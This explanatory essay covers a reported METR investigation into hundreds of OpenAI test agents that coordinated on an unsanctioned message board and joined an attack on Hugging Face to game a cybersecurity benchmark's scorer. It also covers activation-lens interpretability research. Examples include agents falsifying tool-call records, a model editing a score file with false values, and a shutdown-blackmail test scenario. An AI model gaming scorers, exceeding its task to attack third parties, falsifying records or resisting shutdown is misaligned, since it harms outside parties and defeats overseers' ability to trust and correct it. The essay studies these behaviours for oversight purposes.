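In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators sampled 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact tool calls that wrote them.

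They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, more than by a wish to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. An AI model labelled the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
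|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives, so these counts do not show which one they acted on. When the model had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR considers these two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other runs to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

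The agents' behaviour supports the conclusion independently of these labels. Before the attack, most message board activity was about ways to fool the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had less reason to look for genuine solutions. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs they had to attack. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

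In their chains of thought, the agents wrote that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any that showed cheating. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed with an answer they had already worked out. Like the household robot that overlooked a bottle of beer, they acted on a false premise, and an observer who knew only their actions and how the scoring worked would have struggled to guess it.

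The reasoning was less useful for predicting what would stop an agent. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent concluded "We should continue" after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

METR calls its answers preliminary and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. Several of the limits concern the records and the way the investigators read them:

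- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. This model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it gave misleading reports.
- In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The cases that METR found were small tests. A search for agents that manipulated their own chains of thought found none.
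- The investigators could not run the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. They therefore had no way to replay a run with a change, for example by telling an agent that nobody would check its transcript and seeing whether it still joined.

METR's negative findings are less reliable evidence than its positive ones. Its scans found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, but a motive missing from the text may still have played a part. In the hint experiments, models often left out a factor that had changed their answers.

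### Evidence from activations

A model's activations are the numbers that it computes internally, layer by layer, as it processes text. They could reveal something that influenced an action but never appeared in the reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for reading them called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words the activations at a given point make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later:

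```
J_l      =  average of  ∂h(final, t') / ∂h(l, t)    for t' ≥ t
lens(h)  =  softmax( W · norm(J_l h) )
```

Here h(l, t) is the activation vector at layer *l* and position *t*. The first line measures how a small change in this vector affects the final layer at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The model's matrix W converts final-layer activations into a score for each word, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, not just what it says in one context.

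To test whether the model uses these words in its reasoning, the researchers replaced one with another inside the network. They asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This resembles changing a belief at a choice point and selecting a plan again, except that the researchers had to find out which numbers represented the belief.

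In one example involving an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its reply without comment. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them, which suggests that it omitted the results because it had identified them as a trick. Someone reading only a log of its messages could not have told this from an oversight.

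Activations can also help confirm a reason that the model did write down. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When researchers suppressed the activations for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of its restraint, but not the only one, since it still refused in the other 167 runs, often on ethical grounds.

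A word can appear in the lens without affecting the action. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases, but the model did not use that copy of the information to continue the passage.

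A single word also doesn't amount to a reason. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read false search results, when Sonnet 4.5 recognized a test, and when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug that it had failed to find. The researchers had to work out from the context what was fake in each case. Some words are also present all the time. In a model trained to exploit biases in its reward system, "reward" and "bias" appeared even for neutral prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. These words are good evidence of what the training did, but they do not explain the model's answer to the multiplication.

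The lens also misses concepts that do not correspond to a single token, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through this part, and suggest that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass it. Finding no motive with the lens is therefore no more conclusive than finding none in the chain of thought.

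Investigators also need access to the model. They can recompute the activations by feeding the recorded text through the same model again, so they do not have to store them during the run. At the time of METR's investigation, even OpenAI's researchers could not do this for most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model.
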